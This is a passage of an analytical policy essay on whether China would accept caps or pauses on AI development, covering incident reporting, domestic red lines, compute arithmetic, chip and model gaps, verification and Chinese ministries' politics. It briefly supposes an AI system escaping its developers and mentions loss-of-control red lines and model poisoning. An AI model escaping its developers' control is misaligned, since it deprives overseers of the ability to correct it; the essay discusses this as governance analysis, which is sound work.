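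Other governments are building parts of such a system. Under the European Union's code of practice, a developer has two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. California allows 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents, according to Zhang and colleagues. All of these reports go to the developer's own regulators. An agreement to share urgent ones with other countries would be a modest and useful addition.

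International standards have so far dealt more with commerce. China has led the development of 78 of them, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Forty-nine are for particular applications, including smart cities and manufacturing, and 29 cover common foundations such as data governance and trustworthiness. China has also worked with several countries on a guideline for the risks of generative AI, but the examples its market regulator gave were deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models with corrupted data. The NDRC's programme for international cooperation has eight initiatives, including one on safety governance and another to widen access to computing power, according to Lexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026).

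A system that escapes from its developers is a harder case, because other countries need the developer to be careful beforehand, and a warning afterwards may be no use. Suppose, for illustration, that a precaution reduces a country's growth by 10 units and prevents 8 units of expected harm at home and another 8 abroad. A government that counts only its own interests will not take the precaution, because it would have a net loss of 2. If two countries both took it, each would avoid 16 units of harm and lose 10 of growth, a net gain of 6. Under safety in parallel, each country will take only the precautions whose benefits at home outweigh the lost growth, so neither will take those that are worthwhile only if both do.

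Sheehan could answer that the worst disasters would do so much damage at home that self-interest is enough. That is probably true of a government that believes in the danger, but less so of one that thinks disaster is unlikely and the loss of its position in AI is certain. Sheehan accepts that his approach "might well prove insufficient", depending on how the technology develops, and that the two countries would then have to adapt quickly. They would only be starting to negotiate a binding agreement when they already needed one.

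### When a domestic rule becomes a capability limit

Chinese regulators can already keep a model off the market. Under rules the Cyberspace Administration of China issued in 2023, a company whose public AI service could influence opinion or mobilise people must register it and pass a security assessment before release. The assessment covers matters such as "core socialist values", discrimination and reliability. A developer that fails can still keep the model, study it and make it more powerful, because the rules restrict who may use a system without limiting who may build one or how capable it may be.

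Zhang and colleagues would like the state to go further. They care more about preventing a catastrophe than about limiting the damage afterwards, which they compare to caring more about fire-resistant building codes than fire escapes. They propose requiring every developer of advanced models to maintain a "frontier safety policy", a plan that names certain dangerous abilities, explains how the company will test for them, and commits it in advance to particular safeguards if a model passes a threshold. They point out that China's 2025 standard for generative AI already sets numerical pass marks, and see this as a sign that regulators would accept thresholds for capability. This seems optimistic, because the existing rules mainly concern harmful content and ordinary security, and refusing to approve a model that gives too many forbidden answers is very different from refusing one because it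 is too capable.

A voluntary Chinese scheme comes closest to a true limit. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk framework with "yellow lines", which call for more safeguards and oversight, and "red lines" for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. A model that crosses a red line may face restrictions on its release or further development. If the new AI law made the restrictions on further development compulsory, China would have a domestic limit on AI capabilities.

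| Rule | Effect on a model with a dangerous ability | Capability limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Security assessment before release (in force) | The developer may not offer it to the public | No |
| Compulsory frontier safety policy (proposed by Zhang and colleagues) | The developer must apply the safeguards it promised | Only if the safeguards include stopping |
| Shanghai red lines (voluntary) | Release or further development may stop | Yes, if the law made a halt to development compulsory |

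Unlike an international limit, a domestic limit of this kind would let Chinese officials set the threshold, run the tests and decide when to change the rule, and no foreign inspector would count China's chips. Wang has promised regular reviews. These differences matter to the ministries, so a ministry could reject every international ceiling and still approve a law that stopped a particular Chinese model.

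But a strict domestic limit would stop Chinese developers and leave American ones free to continue. An official who mainly fears falling further behind ought to dislike it more than an international limit that bound both countries. If China acts alone, the most likely result is therefore a weak rule, unless Chinese leaders come to see a dangerous model as a threat to China itself. Even then, regulators would need tests that reveal what a model can do before it does it, and Qing Yuan doubts that the traditional tests are good enough.

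## Whether a cap would fix the gap between China and the United States

Arithmetic can settle part of the dispute over whether a cap would keep China behind the United States. The answer depends on what the cap limits and on whether the gap is measured as a ratio of computing power, an absolute difference, or the number of months between the two countries' best models. It also depends on what would happen without a cap, since a cap can take away China's chance of catching up only if China had one.

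### An example with ten units and two

Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has 10 units of AI compute and China has 2. If both agree to add no more chips, the ratio stays at 5 to 1 and the difference at 8 units for as long as the agreement lasts. If they instead let both stocks grow by 20 per cent a year, the ratio after three years is still 5 to 1, but the difference has widened to about 13.8 units. The United States adds 7.3 units over those three years and China only 1.5, even though equal percentages sound fair.

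If neither country could hold more than 10 units, by contrast, the United States would have to stop building while China continued. China would need a fivefold increase to reach that ceiling, which would take about 2.3 years if its stock doubled every year and almost nine years if it grew by 20 per cent a year. MIIT's plan to expand capacity more than fivefold between 2025 and 2030 would get it there in five years. Because a common ceiling would let China catch up, it would suit China very well, but it is hard to imagine Washington agreeing to it.

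The alternative to all of these is no limit. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that the computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If both countries' stocks grew at that pace, the United States would have 156 units after three years and China 31.

| Rule (illustration) | US after three years | China after three years | Ratio | Difference |
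|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, both stocks grow 2.5-fold a year | 156 | 31 | 5:1 | 125 |
| Both stocks frozen | 10 | 2 | 5:1 | 8 |
| Both stocks grow 20 per cent a year | 17.3 | 3.5 | 5:1 | 13.8 |
| Ceiling of 10 units for each country, China doubling every year | 10 | 10 | 1:1 | 0 |

If both countries' stocks would otherwise grow at the same rate, the freeze leaves China's relative position unchanged and prevents the difference from growing from 8 units to 125. The result changes if China would otherwise grow faster than the United States. If the Chinese stock tripled every year and the American one grew 2.5-fold, the ratio of American to Chinese stock would shrink by a sixth each year, and China would draw level in just under nine years. A freeze would then take away a real, though distant, prospect of catching up.

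### Limits on training runs and abilities, and pauses

A ceiling on the compute used in each training run would not limit either country's total compute, but it could close the gap in the size of their largest runs, which a freeze would preserve. Suppose governments set the ceiling at the size of the largest American runs, and the largest Chinese runs use a fifth as much compute. If Chinese developers double the size of their runs every year, they would reach the ceiling in about 2.3 years, and American developers could not move further ahead in the meantime. Without the ceiling, American runs would keep growing too, and if both countries' runs grew at the same rate, China would never catch up.

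A lower cap would close the gap immediately. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the 10²⁴ FLOP that the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would allow, so Chinese developers could already train at the limit.

Under a cap on the size of training runs, China would still have only a fifth as many chips as the United States. American companies could carry out five runs of the maximum size for every Chinese one, keep the best result and run five times as many copies of it. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) starts from an American lead of nine to one in total compute. If China put half of its one unit into research, the United States could match that and have 8.5 units left for running AI systems, 17 times China's remaining half unit. A rule that equalised the compute used for research would therefore leave a wider gap in deployment than in total compute.

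A capability limit stops the leader first. If Chinese models were six months behind and both governments banned any model more capable than today's best American one, Chinese developers would reach that level in about six months, perhaps sooner, because they could study an existing system. Without the ban, American developers would have built more capable models by then. A ban on superintelligence would have this effect only once somebody came close to building it, when the leading country would again have to stop first.

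Of these rules, a pause comes closest to freezing the gap, because every developer stops where it is. If China is six months behind when the pause starts, it will still be six months behind when the pause ends. That hurts China if its developers were catching up and helps it if they were falling behind. A pause on training alone would also not slow the growth of the American lead in chips. In the example, 2.5-fold annual growth would widen that lead from 8 units to 50 during a two-year pause.

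### Chips and data centres

The real gap in compute is larger than 5 to 1. Bogaart and colleagues put 72 per cent of the AI compute that has come into use since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1. Dan Wang's estimate in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026) is also 7 to 1, and Parrack's is 9 to 1.

These ratios are less exact than they look, partly because Chinese companies rent a lot of compute abroad. Avdeev (2026), in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* ("China gets round US sanctions through the cloud"), cites a South China Morning Post report that puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of 1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. MIIT's total of 2,592 exaFLOPS for capacity inside China equals about 2.6 million H100s, if the ministry measures computing speed in a similar way. China's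 rented capacity would then be more than a third of what it has at home. A cap that counted chips by location would count the rented ones toward the host countries' totals, while counting them by user would require access to cloud companies' customer records.

The outlook for Chinese chips is poor, at least until 2030. In another Epoch AI analysis, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's main chip for the year, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the computing speed of Nvidia's B300, so the chips Huawei makes will have roughly 1/25 of the total computing power of Nvidia's.

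Somala and Bye trace much of this to manufacturing. Huawei's supplier, SMIC, cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, because American export controls keep the best lithography machines out of China. Chinese replacements will probably not arrive until after 2030. Huawei plans to compensate with larger chips, less precise but faster arithmetic, and systems that link 8,192 chips. It also wants to stack layers of circuits, but its Ascend chips will not use the technique until 2030, and Nvidia may have stacked chips in 2028. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind in both the performance of its chips and the total compute it produces.

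If both companies grow at the same steady rate, a constant four-year lag keeps the ratio between them roughly constant. If Somala and Bye are right, the table's row for no limit and equal growth is a fair guide to the rest of the decade, and a cap would not deprive China of an imminent lead in chips. Other forecasts are similar. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) mention congressional projections that China will be able to make a chip as good as Nvidia's H200 in 2028, about four years after the H200 went on sale. Their Chinese contacts thought that usable Chinese machines for the most advanced lithography were about five years away.

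The ratio of American to Chinese total compute could even rise. When output grows this quickly, new chips soon outnumber old ones, so if China relied on Huawei alone, it could not keep a stock as large as a seventh or a ninth of the American one. It has avoided this so far because it also buys or rents foreign chips and has other domestic makers. MIIT's target of fivefold growth in five years does not imply a rapid catch-up either. That is about 38 per cent a year, far below the recent global pace, although capacity has lately grown faster than the plan requires.

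Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of the largest AI sites in China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026), by Cottier and Bye, estimates that it has about 113,000 working Ascend chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use from the number and size of their cooling units, then matched this with Huawei's chip sales. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI site in the world, has about 14 times as much capacity, and Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

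Electricity is China's best hope of narrowing the gap. Zhou Li, in *从技术变革到全球治理* (2026) ("From technological change to global governance"), reports a common view in the industry that power has replaced chips as the main shortage limiting expansion. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, describe a vast build-out of power generation that could help China catch up. Cheap power makes it easier to run many inefficient chips, but somebody still has to make them. If American companies ran short of electricity and Chinese factories solved their manufacturing problems, China could start to catch up, and it would then lose more from a freeze.

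### Why Chinese models are only months behind

Chinese developers publish many of their best models as open weights, which anyone can download, so researchers often estimate China's lag by comparing open-weight models with closed American ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched each open one. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and by this measure it grows by one day every day until a better open model comes out.

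Most other measurements give longer lags. In May 2026 Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January on its index of general capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October, found a lag of six to seven months on a narrower set of skills, those used in cybersecurity. The best open model in that test was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK's AI Security Institute put the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Wang estimates that Chinese laboratories in general are six to nine months behind.

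The size of the measured gap depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on an online forum, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably more reliable. Zhou says the gap at the frontier keeps narrowing and cites a cybersecurity test on which GLM-5.3 ranked first in the world, ahead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Barry found the same model half a year behind on an index that combines several tests.

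A country's best model is also not always open-weight. Alibaba keeps some models closed, as Graylin and colleagues note, and American companies have unreleased models. Still, China is months behind in models by all of these figures, and years behind in chips by Somala and Bye's estimate.

These two gaps can coexist partly because extra compute has diminishing returns for research. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, a smaller gap than the national one, and that this may make its research only 1.9 times as fast. Experiments often have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so doubling a laboratory's chips does not halve the time its research takes. Much of the total American compute is also used to serve customers.

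Rapid progress also shortens the lag that a given gap in compute produces. Assume, for illustration, that the compute used in the largest training runs grows 2.5-fold a year and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. A developer's effective compute then grows 7.5-fold a year, or about 3.5-fold in 0.62 years. A laboratory whose rival has 3.5 times as much compute would therefore reach the rival's present position in about seven and a half months.

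By the same calculation, China's reported lag could nearly double under a freeze on compute even though the gap in effective compute stayed the same. If only algorithms improved, the laboratory with fewer chips would take about 14 months to reach its rival's earlier level.

Followers also have an easier task than pioneers because they know which methods worked, can read published research, and can train on the answers of American models. Chinese developers can also use foreign hardware. Graylin and colleagues heard in Shanghai that companies still train the most advanced Chinese models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they reach through partners outside China.

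That support may be weakening. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, a newsletter that draws on press reports, says the US government and American laboratories moved in November to block smuggled chips, overseas rentals and distillation together, and expects the American lead to grow to nine months. If it does, a pause agreed beforehand would have been good for China, but if Zhou is right about the trend, a pause would hurt China. The AI Security Institute's figures imply that China's lag in cybersecurity shrank by about two and a half months in a year, and at that rate China would catch up in a little over two years. This is a crude projection from two overlapping ranges, but a Chinese official could reasonably hope it proves right.

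### Better algorithms

The example treats a unit of compute as if it always produced the same ability. But efficiency is assumed to triple each year, so a fixed cap would slow progress without stopping it. After three years, a training run at the cap would achieve what once took 27 times as much compute.

It is hard to predict which side would gain from a cap. If training runs cannot grow, developers will compete on algorithms, and the side with more chips can test more ideas. But successful ideas tend to spread, and Chinese developers have had years of practice at getting more from limited resources. Yang already recommends that China compete on "intelligence density", the intelligence a country gets from each unit of resources, and a cap would force American companies to do the same.

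Governments could respond by lowering the ceiling every year, but they would have to cut it to a third each time to cancel a threefold gain in efficiency. In the example, where Chinese runs start at a fifth of the ceiling and double every year, they would reach the falling ceiling after about eleven months instead of 2.3 years. American developers would surely resist having to make their runs smaller. Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research, which could hold China back if the banned work included the methods it uses to make up for having fewer chips.

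### Unreleased models and cheating

Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached their scores earlier with private models. A cap on new training runs would leave American companies with those models. If the best unreleased American model were six months ahead of the best public one, a pause today would freeze the lag at about nine months instead of three. China would need a way to find out which models American companies already had, and an agreement would also have to specify whether those companies could keep using them.

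Cheating would also affect the two countries unequally, and both governments would have reason to worry about it. If each hid a tenth of its chips in the example, China would conceal 0.2 units and the United States 1 unit, equal to half of China's total. But a hidden cluster of a given size would change China's position more, because it would be larger relative to the rest of China's chips.

Satellites can find large data centres but cannot count chips accurately. Cottier and Bye give a range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents around their estimate for Horinger, almost a factor of four. That range is narrow enough to tell Horinger from Colossus 2 but far too wide to verify a freeze on national totals, which would need a registry of chips and inspectors to check it. Belfield proposes giving every advanced chip a unique identity, auditing its owners at random and perhaps adding features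 to the chip that reveal its location or any tampering.

The lower the cap, the easier it is to hide a training run that exceeds it. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its rated speed, and a long training run can reasonably be assumed to get 40 per cent of that. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the usual reporting threshold, would then occupy 100,000 H100s for about a month, which only a few sites in the world could manage. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need 1,000 H100s for the same time, a number many companies and universities could find.

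This explains why Scher and colleagues would monitor any cluster of more than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to complete a training run at the proposed limit. It also gives China an awkward choice, because a low ceiling does the most to cancel the American advantage in training but requires inspectors in far more buildings.

### Export controls that stay in force

The assumption that China doubles the size of its training runs every year depends on China getting enough chips. Suppose the United States accepted a ceiling on the size of each run but kept its export controls, as Amodei would during any safety talks. If the controls slowed the growth of Chinese runs to 20 per cent a year, China would need almost nine years to reach a ceiling five times the size of its current runs.

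China could reach a ceiling near 10²⁶ FLOP much sooner. At 40 per cent of its rated speed, the Horinger site could complete a run of that size in about five weeks and one of 10²⁴ in about nine hours. These estimates are probably too low, because linking so many Ascend chips is difficult and engineers lose time adapting models to them. Even if the 10²⁶ run took three times as long, China could do it with domestic chips at a single site.

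Without a cap, the largest training runs could become too big for Chinese developers to attempt. In 2024 Belfield thought that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be possible by 2030, at a cumulative cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. That run would take almost 200 years at Horinger as it stands and 14 years at Colossus 2. American companies would therefore also have to build far larger sites, but they have the money and the suppliers to do it. According to Brookings, the four biggest American cloud companies plan to spend a total of $650 billion on AI in a single year.

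Export controls would hurt China more in running models than in training them. Graylin and colleagues think Huawei's strategy of linking thousands of weaker chips is expensive but workable for training, and much less effective at lowering the cost of running a model. If a cap limited training runs, competition would depend more on how cheaply each country could run its models. The United States could therefore accept equality in training and still keep a big advantage in the number of AI systems at work in its economy or armed forces.

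A Chinese negotiator could ask for chips in return for accepting a cap, which Belfield's plan already allows. Even under the cap, China would then have more compute than it does under the present controls. Opponents in Beijing would find it hard to call that a freeze, but they could point out that Washington might stop the chip deliveries at any time.

### Where the freeze argument holds

The argument is right about limits on national compute that start from what each country already has. Freezing stocks preserves the American advantage, and letting both countries grow by the same percentage preserves the ratio but widens the absolute gap. But the argument is much stronger against a permanent rule than a temporary one. If the forecasts for Huawei are correct, China would lose little or no ground to the United States under an agreement that expired in 2030. A permanent agreement would deny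 China whatever it could gain from its own lithography machines in the 2030s.

The argument that a cap would lock in the American lead fails if the cap limits training runs to the present American level or lower, or bans abilities that American models already have or are about to reach. Such rules would stop the United States while letting China continue to advance. The United States would still have the advantage of running more systems, but China faces that disadvantage with or without a limit.

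The effect of a pause depends on whether China's lag is shrinking and how good the unreleased American models are, neither of which either government can easily establish. On the public evidence, a one-year pause would keep China three to ten months behind the United States, which is a modest sacrifice if the danger is real. A twenty-year pause would be a much larger sacrifice, because China would lose two decades in which to catch up.

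A slowdown by the United States alone would narrow the gap. This is presumably why Hal Brands argues in *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) that Washington should get serious about "reciprocal Chinese restraint" if it is considering a slowdown.

On these figures, a low ceiling on training runs would disadvantage China the least, especially if it came with access to foreign chips. But it would also bring the most inspectors into Chinese data centres, and an official who accepted the figures could still refuse to let them in.

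## Whether the ministries hold this view as their own and can impose it

It is hard to find an official at the NDRC, MIIT or MOST who has publicly objected to a ceiling on AI, though officials there may well dislike the idea. A Chinese-language news search for the NDRC's remarks on AI turns up plans for more computing power and an AI law, but no rejection of a compute cap or an international pause. MIIT and MOST do not appear in the coverage of the exchanges with Amodei in September and December 2026. Either ministry could still have objected in a speech or a trade newspaper that the general press ignored.

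### Who has rejected a slowdown

The foreign ministry, state media and individual experts have all rejected a slowdown. The commerce ministry probably has not, although Stan quotes it calling Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". On 9 September, three days before the essay came out, the ministry used nearly the same words about the American accusation that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale. In that statement, which appears in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry threatened countermeasures, offered "constructive and professional discussions" with the United States, and did not mention a slowdown. Stan took the quotation from Global Times, and someone seems to have presented the earlier remark as a response to the essay.

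The foreign ministry's reply is genuine, but it is weak evidence of what the rest of the government thinks. The Associated Press reports that Guo Jiakun was answering a question about the essay at a regular press conference. The foreign ministry holds one nearly every working day, and foreign reporters ask about American statements there. The NDRC's routine briefings are monthly and mostly about the economy. Even if all three ministries had objected strongly to Amodei's plan, the public would probably have learned of the objections from Guo.

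State media relied on researchers. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang called the proposals "hostile" and "groundless", and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua said Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese open-source competitors. Liu Shaoshan, who works at an AI and robotics institute in Shenzhen, accused technology companies of exaggerating their products' power, but also said people should take the long-term risks seriously.

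Officials may have been rejecting the attack on China in Amodei's essay more than the idea of slowing down. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), Zhuang and Sheehan point out that Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies talked about slowing AI in June and July. Some Chinese newspapers covered this, but the government made no statement. It reacted in September, when Amodei combined the proposal with a warning about the Communist Party and with measures that he hoped would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

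Zhuang and Sheehan found that much of China's technology and policy community was sceptical of a slowdown but did not reject it outright. Some doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that the plan could work. In conversation, a few influential members of the AI policy community showed interest in pacing as one possible response to the risks. These private remarks are weak evidence of what a ministry would say in a meeting, but they are a reason not to assume that Guo's reply is the settled opinion of everyone who works on AI in Beijing.

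### What the stance is inferred from

The NDRC has said a good deal about AI within its own remit. On 31 July 2026 its spokesman, Jiang Yi, praised faster domestic innovation, mentioned the trillion-parameter models that DeepSeek and Moonshot had released, and promised to speed up work on an AI law, according to IT Home, a Chinese technology site. He also said that AI development must be "led by people" and do good, Securities Times reported. In November another NDRC official repeated the promise of a law, and the commission called on other countries to face the safety challenges together and develop standards jointly, according to Sina.

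The July briefing was the third in a row at which the NDRC discussed computing power. Before 2026, it had rarely answered questions on the subject directly. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by China's state broadcaster, took the change as a signal of where the country was heading. The NDRC reported that computing capacity for AI had reached 2.8 times its level of a year earlier, and that the first cluster of 100,000 entirely Chinese-made AI chips was in operation. It also cited an estimate that building the national computing network would attract about 4 trillion yuan (about $600 billion) of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030, mostly from companies. The four biggest American cloud companies plan to spend slightly more than that on AI in a single year.

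Outsiders infer the ministries' stance from material like this on each body's mandate, its targets, and where the money goes. The inference is reasonable up to a point, since an official whose superiors track computing capacity in exaFLOPS will not welcome a rule that caps it. But the official would have the same reason to object if China were ahead of the United States, so the targets are evidence for the development-first stance but hardly any for the freeze argument. The targets also can't show how an official would react to a cap on training runs alone.

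The inference is weakest for MOST. Unlike MIIT, it has no compute target, and in 2021 one of its advisory committees, chaired by Xue Lan, published ethical norms that called for keeping AI under human control at all times. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) treats this document as the first significant appearance of worries about catastrophic risk in Chinese policy. MOST funds frontier research and so has something to lose from a ban on it, but it also has a longer record than the NDRC or MIIT of listening to scientists who worry about where the research leads.

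### A pressure group or a division of labour

If all three ministries do oppose a ceiling, they could be a pressure group inside the state, arguing for growth against more cautious bodies such as the CAC and the Ministry of State Security. Or the top leadership could have decided that China will develop AI quickly and keep it under control, and given the first job to the ministries and the second to the regulators. Foreign negotiators might be able to change China's position in the first case by helping the cautious bodies win their arguments in Beijing, but in the second case little will change until the top leaders change their minds.

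When the CAC issued its regulation on generative AI in July 2023, the NDRC signed second, ahead of five other agencies. This is often cited as a sign of the NDRC's influence. According to Singer and Sheehan, the order of signatures is one measure of a body's influence in the Chinese system, with consequences for budgets and careers. The regulation's content had also moved toward the NDRC's position. The CAC's April 2023 draft would have required developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and output, which was effectively impossible, and the final text was much less strict.

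The NDRC's signature is good evidence that the commission had gained power, but much weaker evidence that it had used that power to overrule the CAC. Singer and Sheehan credit the changes to scholars, who held roundtables and published suggested amendments, and to companies such as Baidu, which lobbied quietly. They do not describe the NDRC arguing for any particular change. The leadership had also given the NDRC its new role as coordinator of AI policy.

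MIIT has gained influence at MOST's expense. According to Sheehan, MOST led the early push for compulsory ethics reviews in sensitive fields of science, including AI, but MIIT took the lead on the final regulation in 2025. The 2023 reorganisation had already moved much of MOST's work on high technology to MIIT, which may explain the change. MIIT, as an industry ministry, may instead have taken over the rule to keep it light, but supporting that explanation would require evidence that MIIT weakened the reviews, not just that it took the lead.

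The China AI Safety and Development Association is the country's nearest equivalent to an AI safety institute. In 2024, while the Biden administration was preparing the first meeting of an international network of such institutes, foreign contacts told China that it would need one of its own even to be considered for an invitation. Parts of the bureaucracy then competed to own the new body. Sheehan and others later heard that the NDRC had won, although the association is not formally part of the government.

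Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people for their 2025 study and found that the government supported the association, but they could not determine the exact relationship. The association's listed telephone number and address were both at Tsinghua. Its members include at least two of MIIT's own research bodies. One is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which tests AI models. The other, the China Center for Information Industry Development, coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association, and has little connection to AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be a member to provide administrative support or to represent the interests of AI development against members who care more about safety.

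If so, that is one of the better signs that somebody in the system sees the two as rival camps. But the association does not test models itself and has no power to restrict them, so a growth lobby would have gained little by taking control of it. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly because China wanted a seat in international discussions, and it would make sense to put a coordinating agency in charge for that purpose.

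### Who goes to the talks

China sent different kinds of delegations to three international meetings on AI, which would be odd if one bloc of ministries controlled its position. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of MOST and former AI scientist, represented China at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety in Britain in November 2023. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the delegation to the Geneva talks with the United States in May 2024, and the Chinese account listed MOST, the NDRC, the CAC and MIIT after it, followed by the Party's foreign affairs commission. Zhang Guoqing, the vice-premier who oversees MIIT, represented China at the Paris summit in February 2025.

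The change from a science ministry in 2023 to MIIT's overseer in 2025 may owe more to the summits' hosts than to industry gaining power in Beijing. Sheehan notes that the French had shifted the subject from safety towards applications. They had also invited a Chinese leader early, whereas Chinese leaders believed that the British invitation had come at the last minute. Accounts differ on who represented China in Paris. Asia Society names a MOST vice-minister and does not mention Zhang in that connection, though both may have attended.

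Geneva is the best test of the three because all the main bodies were there. The foreign ministry led the delegation and the development ministries took part, as one would expect if the leadership had divided the work by function. Nobody outside the government knows what the NDRC's officials told the foreign ministry beforehand. Sheehan thinks it would be logical for the NDRC to lead a future delegation because it coordinates AI policy. If it did, its own view would be much easier to see.

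### The leaders above them

The three ministries have no common boss below the premier, since Ding Xuexiang is responsible for the NDRC and MOST but not MIIT. He Lifeng, the vice-premier who handles trade talks with the United States, also has influence over the NDRC, which he used to run and which his protégé Zheng Shanjie now heads. Asia Society thinks his network still has influence there, regardless of the formal reporting lines. Sheehan lists the same connections but admits not knowing how much they matter.

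This arrangement makes it hard to treat the ministries as a single lobby. The NDRC has more than one patron, MIIT has another, and MOST has been losing work to both of its supposed allies. But Ding's two responsibilities give the development side a direct route into the Politburo Standing Committee, the seven men at the top of the Party. MOST also serves as the office of a Party commission, so it can advise the leadership on where AI is going, which may matter more than any regulation a ministry could sign.

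The more cautious bodies also have powerful connections, such as the CAC's to Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi. But the cautious bodies and the growth bodies use much of the same language. Hengesbaugh reports in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests* that in September the minister of state security called for a "comprehensive security barrier" around AI and, in the same article, for its "healthy and orderly development". The second phrase is Xi's, from the April 2025 Politburo session. The safety framework written under the CAC's guidance puts innovation first, while the NDRC, which would be expected to be the least keen on regulation, has twice promised to speed up the AI law.

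A division of labour explains this better than a fight over growth. The documented fights between agencies are over who handles data, ethics reviews and the safety association. In 2023, for instance, the leadership set up a National Data Administration under the NDRC to put data to economic use. This took some power from the CAC, but the leadership then gave the new body a director from the CAC. Sheehan guesses that this was a compromise. Agencies can compete hard for a task while agreeing, or at least accepting, that China should develop AI as fast as it can.

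Some disagreement about growth must also happen in private, since officials who work on data centres and officials who work on cyberattacks will not weigh the risks in the same way. Sheehan describes the internal politics as "really hard to understand from the outside" and parts of his own account as informed speculation. Much of the case for the NDRC's influence depends on its coordinating role, and researchers know about even that role only from what people told them.

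### How policy has swung since 2017

The history of Chinese AI policy also helps distinguish the two explanations. If the ministries drove policy, one would expect the same ones to keep winning. Singer and Sheehan found instead that a different agency took the lead each time the leadership's priorities changed. They trace the swings between growth and control to the economy and to China's sense that it is behind.

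| Period | China's position in AI, as its leaders saw it | Economic growth | Policy | Leading agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | About 6.5 per cent a year | Heavy investment, little regulation | MOST |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States, or ahead in some fields | 2.3 per cent in 2020, 8.4 per cent in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies, rules on algorithms and deepfakes | CAC |
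| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | 3.1 per cent in 2022, 5.4 per cent in 2023 | Softer rules, AI law postponed | CAC and NDRC |
| From early 2025 | Near the front, after DeepSeek-R1 | Weak economy | Signs of both growth and control | Not yet clear in July 2025 |

The theory is hard to apply to the current period because its two causes now have opposite effects. Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, which should make leaders confident enough to tighten control, but a weak economy should make them want growth. When Singer and Sheehan published the study in July 2025, they expected more control if the economy improved and did not commit to a forecast if it stayed weak.

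They write that the two causes had previously moved together, but their description of 2017 to 2020 does not quite fit. The economy was growing steadily, leaders thought China was behind, and policy was permissive. Perhaps the sense of lagging matters more than the economy. If so, control should tighten as leaders come to see the gap as smaller, even when the economy is weak. But this is a single case, and regulation may have been light in those years simply because the technology was new.

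Events since the study fit the idea reasonably well. The AI law is back on the agenda, and TC260 has written at length about loss of control. Smaller signs had appeared in early 2025, when officials in Zhejiang province were reportedly screening DeepSeek's investors and some of the company's staff had handed in their passports. But the State Council launched AI Plus in the same period, so the leadership seems to have chosen both more control and more growth.

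For an international ceiling, the type of control matters more than the amount. In the strictest years, from 2020 to 2022, the CAC regulated what algorithms showed people, and other authorities fined companies and stopped Ant Group's share sale. None of these measures limited how capable a model could be or how much compute a company could use, and the NDRC was already working on the national computing network. On this record, a smaller lag makes a tougher domestic law more likely but barely raises the chance of a compute cap. Leaders who look at chips, where China is years behind, may not feel confident at all.

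### What the ministries could block

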